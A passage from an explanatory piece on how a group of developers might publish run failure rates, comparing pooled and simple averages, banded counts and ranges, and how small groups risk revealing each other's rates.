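None of the three developers has a failure rate of 20.5%. B started 55% of the runs, so the pooled rate mostly reflects B. The simple average of the three rates is 18.3%, which is more relevant to someone who wants to know how a typical developer performs. The pooled rate can also change when no developer's own failure rate does. If B doubled its runs and a quarter of them still failed, the pooled rate would rise to 75/340 = 22.1%.

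The published total is also compatible with much larger differences. A and C might have had no failures while B had 45 in 120 (37.5%). Readers could not distinguish this case from the original example, although in this case they would have good reason to ask what B was doing differently. The differences in the original example are less telling, because chance would produce differences at least that large nearly one time in five even if all three developers had the same underlying failure rate.

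If enough developers take part, they can show the variation by publishing how many of them fall into each band. For example, a group of 12 might report:

| Failure rate | Developers |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | 5 |
| 10% to under 30% | 4 |
| 30% or more | 3 |

Publishing the number of developers in each band of failure rates would be more informative than a single average of, say, 20%, because it would show that some developers had largely avoided failed runs and others had not. Reynolds and colleagues used bands in a similar way, publishing the number of security incidents in each of five ranges of financial loss. However, the method protects developers only if many take part. With only A, B and C taking part and bands ten percentage points wide, A and C would be in one band and B in the next, so B would know the band of both its rivals.

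A small group could instead publish only the pooled rate, given as a range. Suppose only A and B take part, and everyone knows they started 160 runs in total. An exact rate of 22.5% would let A work out that B's rate was 25%. If they published only "20% to 30%", A could conclude only that B's rate was between about 22% and 35%. Readers would lose less precision than the range's width suggests, because even an exact rate based on 160 runs is uncertain by about six percentage points in either direction as an estimate of future runs.

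The group would have to fix the bands in advance, as with preregistered targets. Otherwise it could present a rate of 20.5% as "15% to 25%" or "under 30%", whichever looked better. Fixed bands can still exaggerate small changes. If one band ended at 20%, a rate that rose from 19.9% to 20.1% would move up a band.
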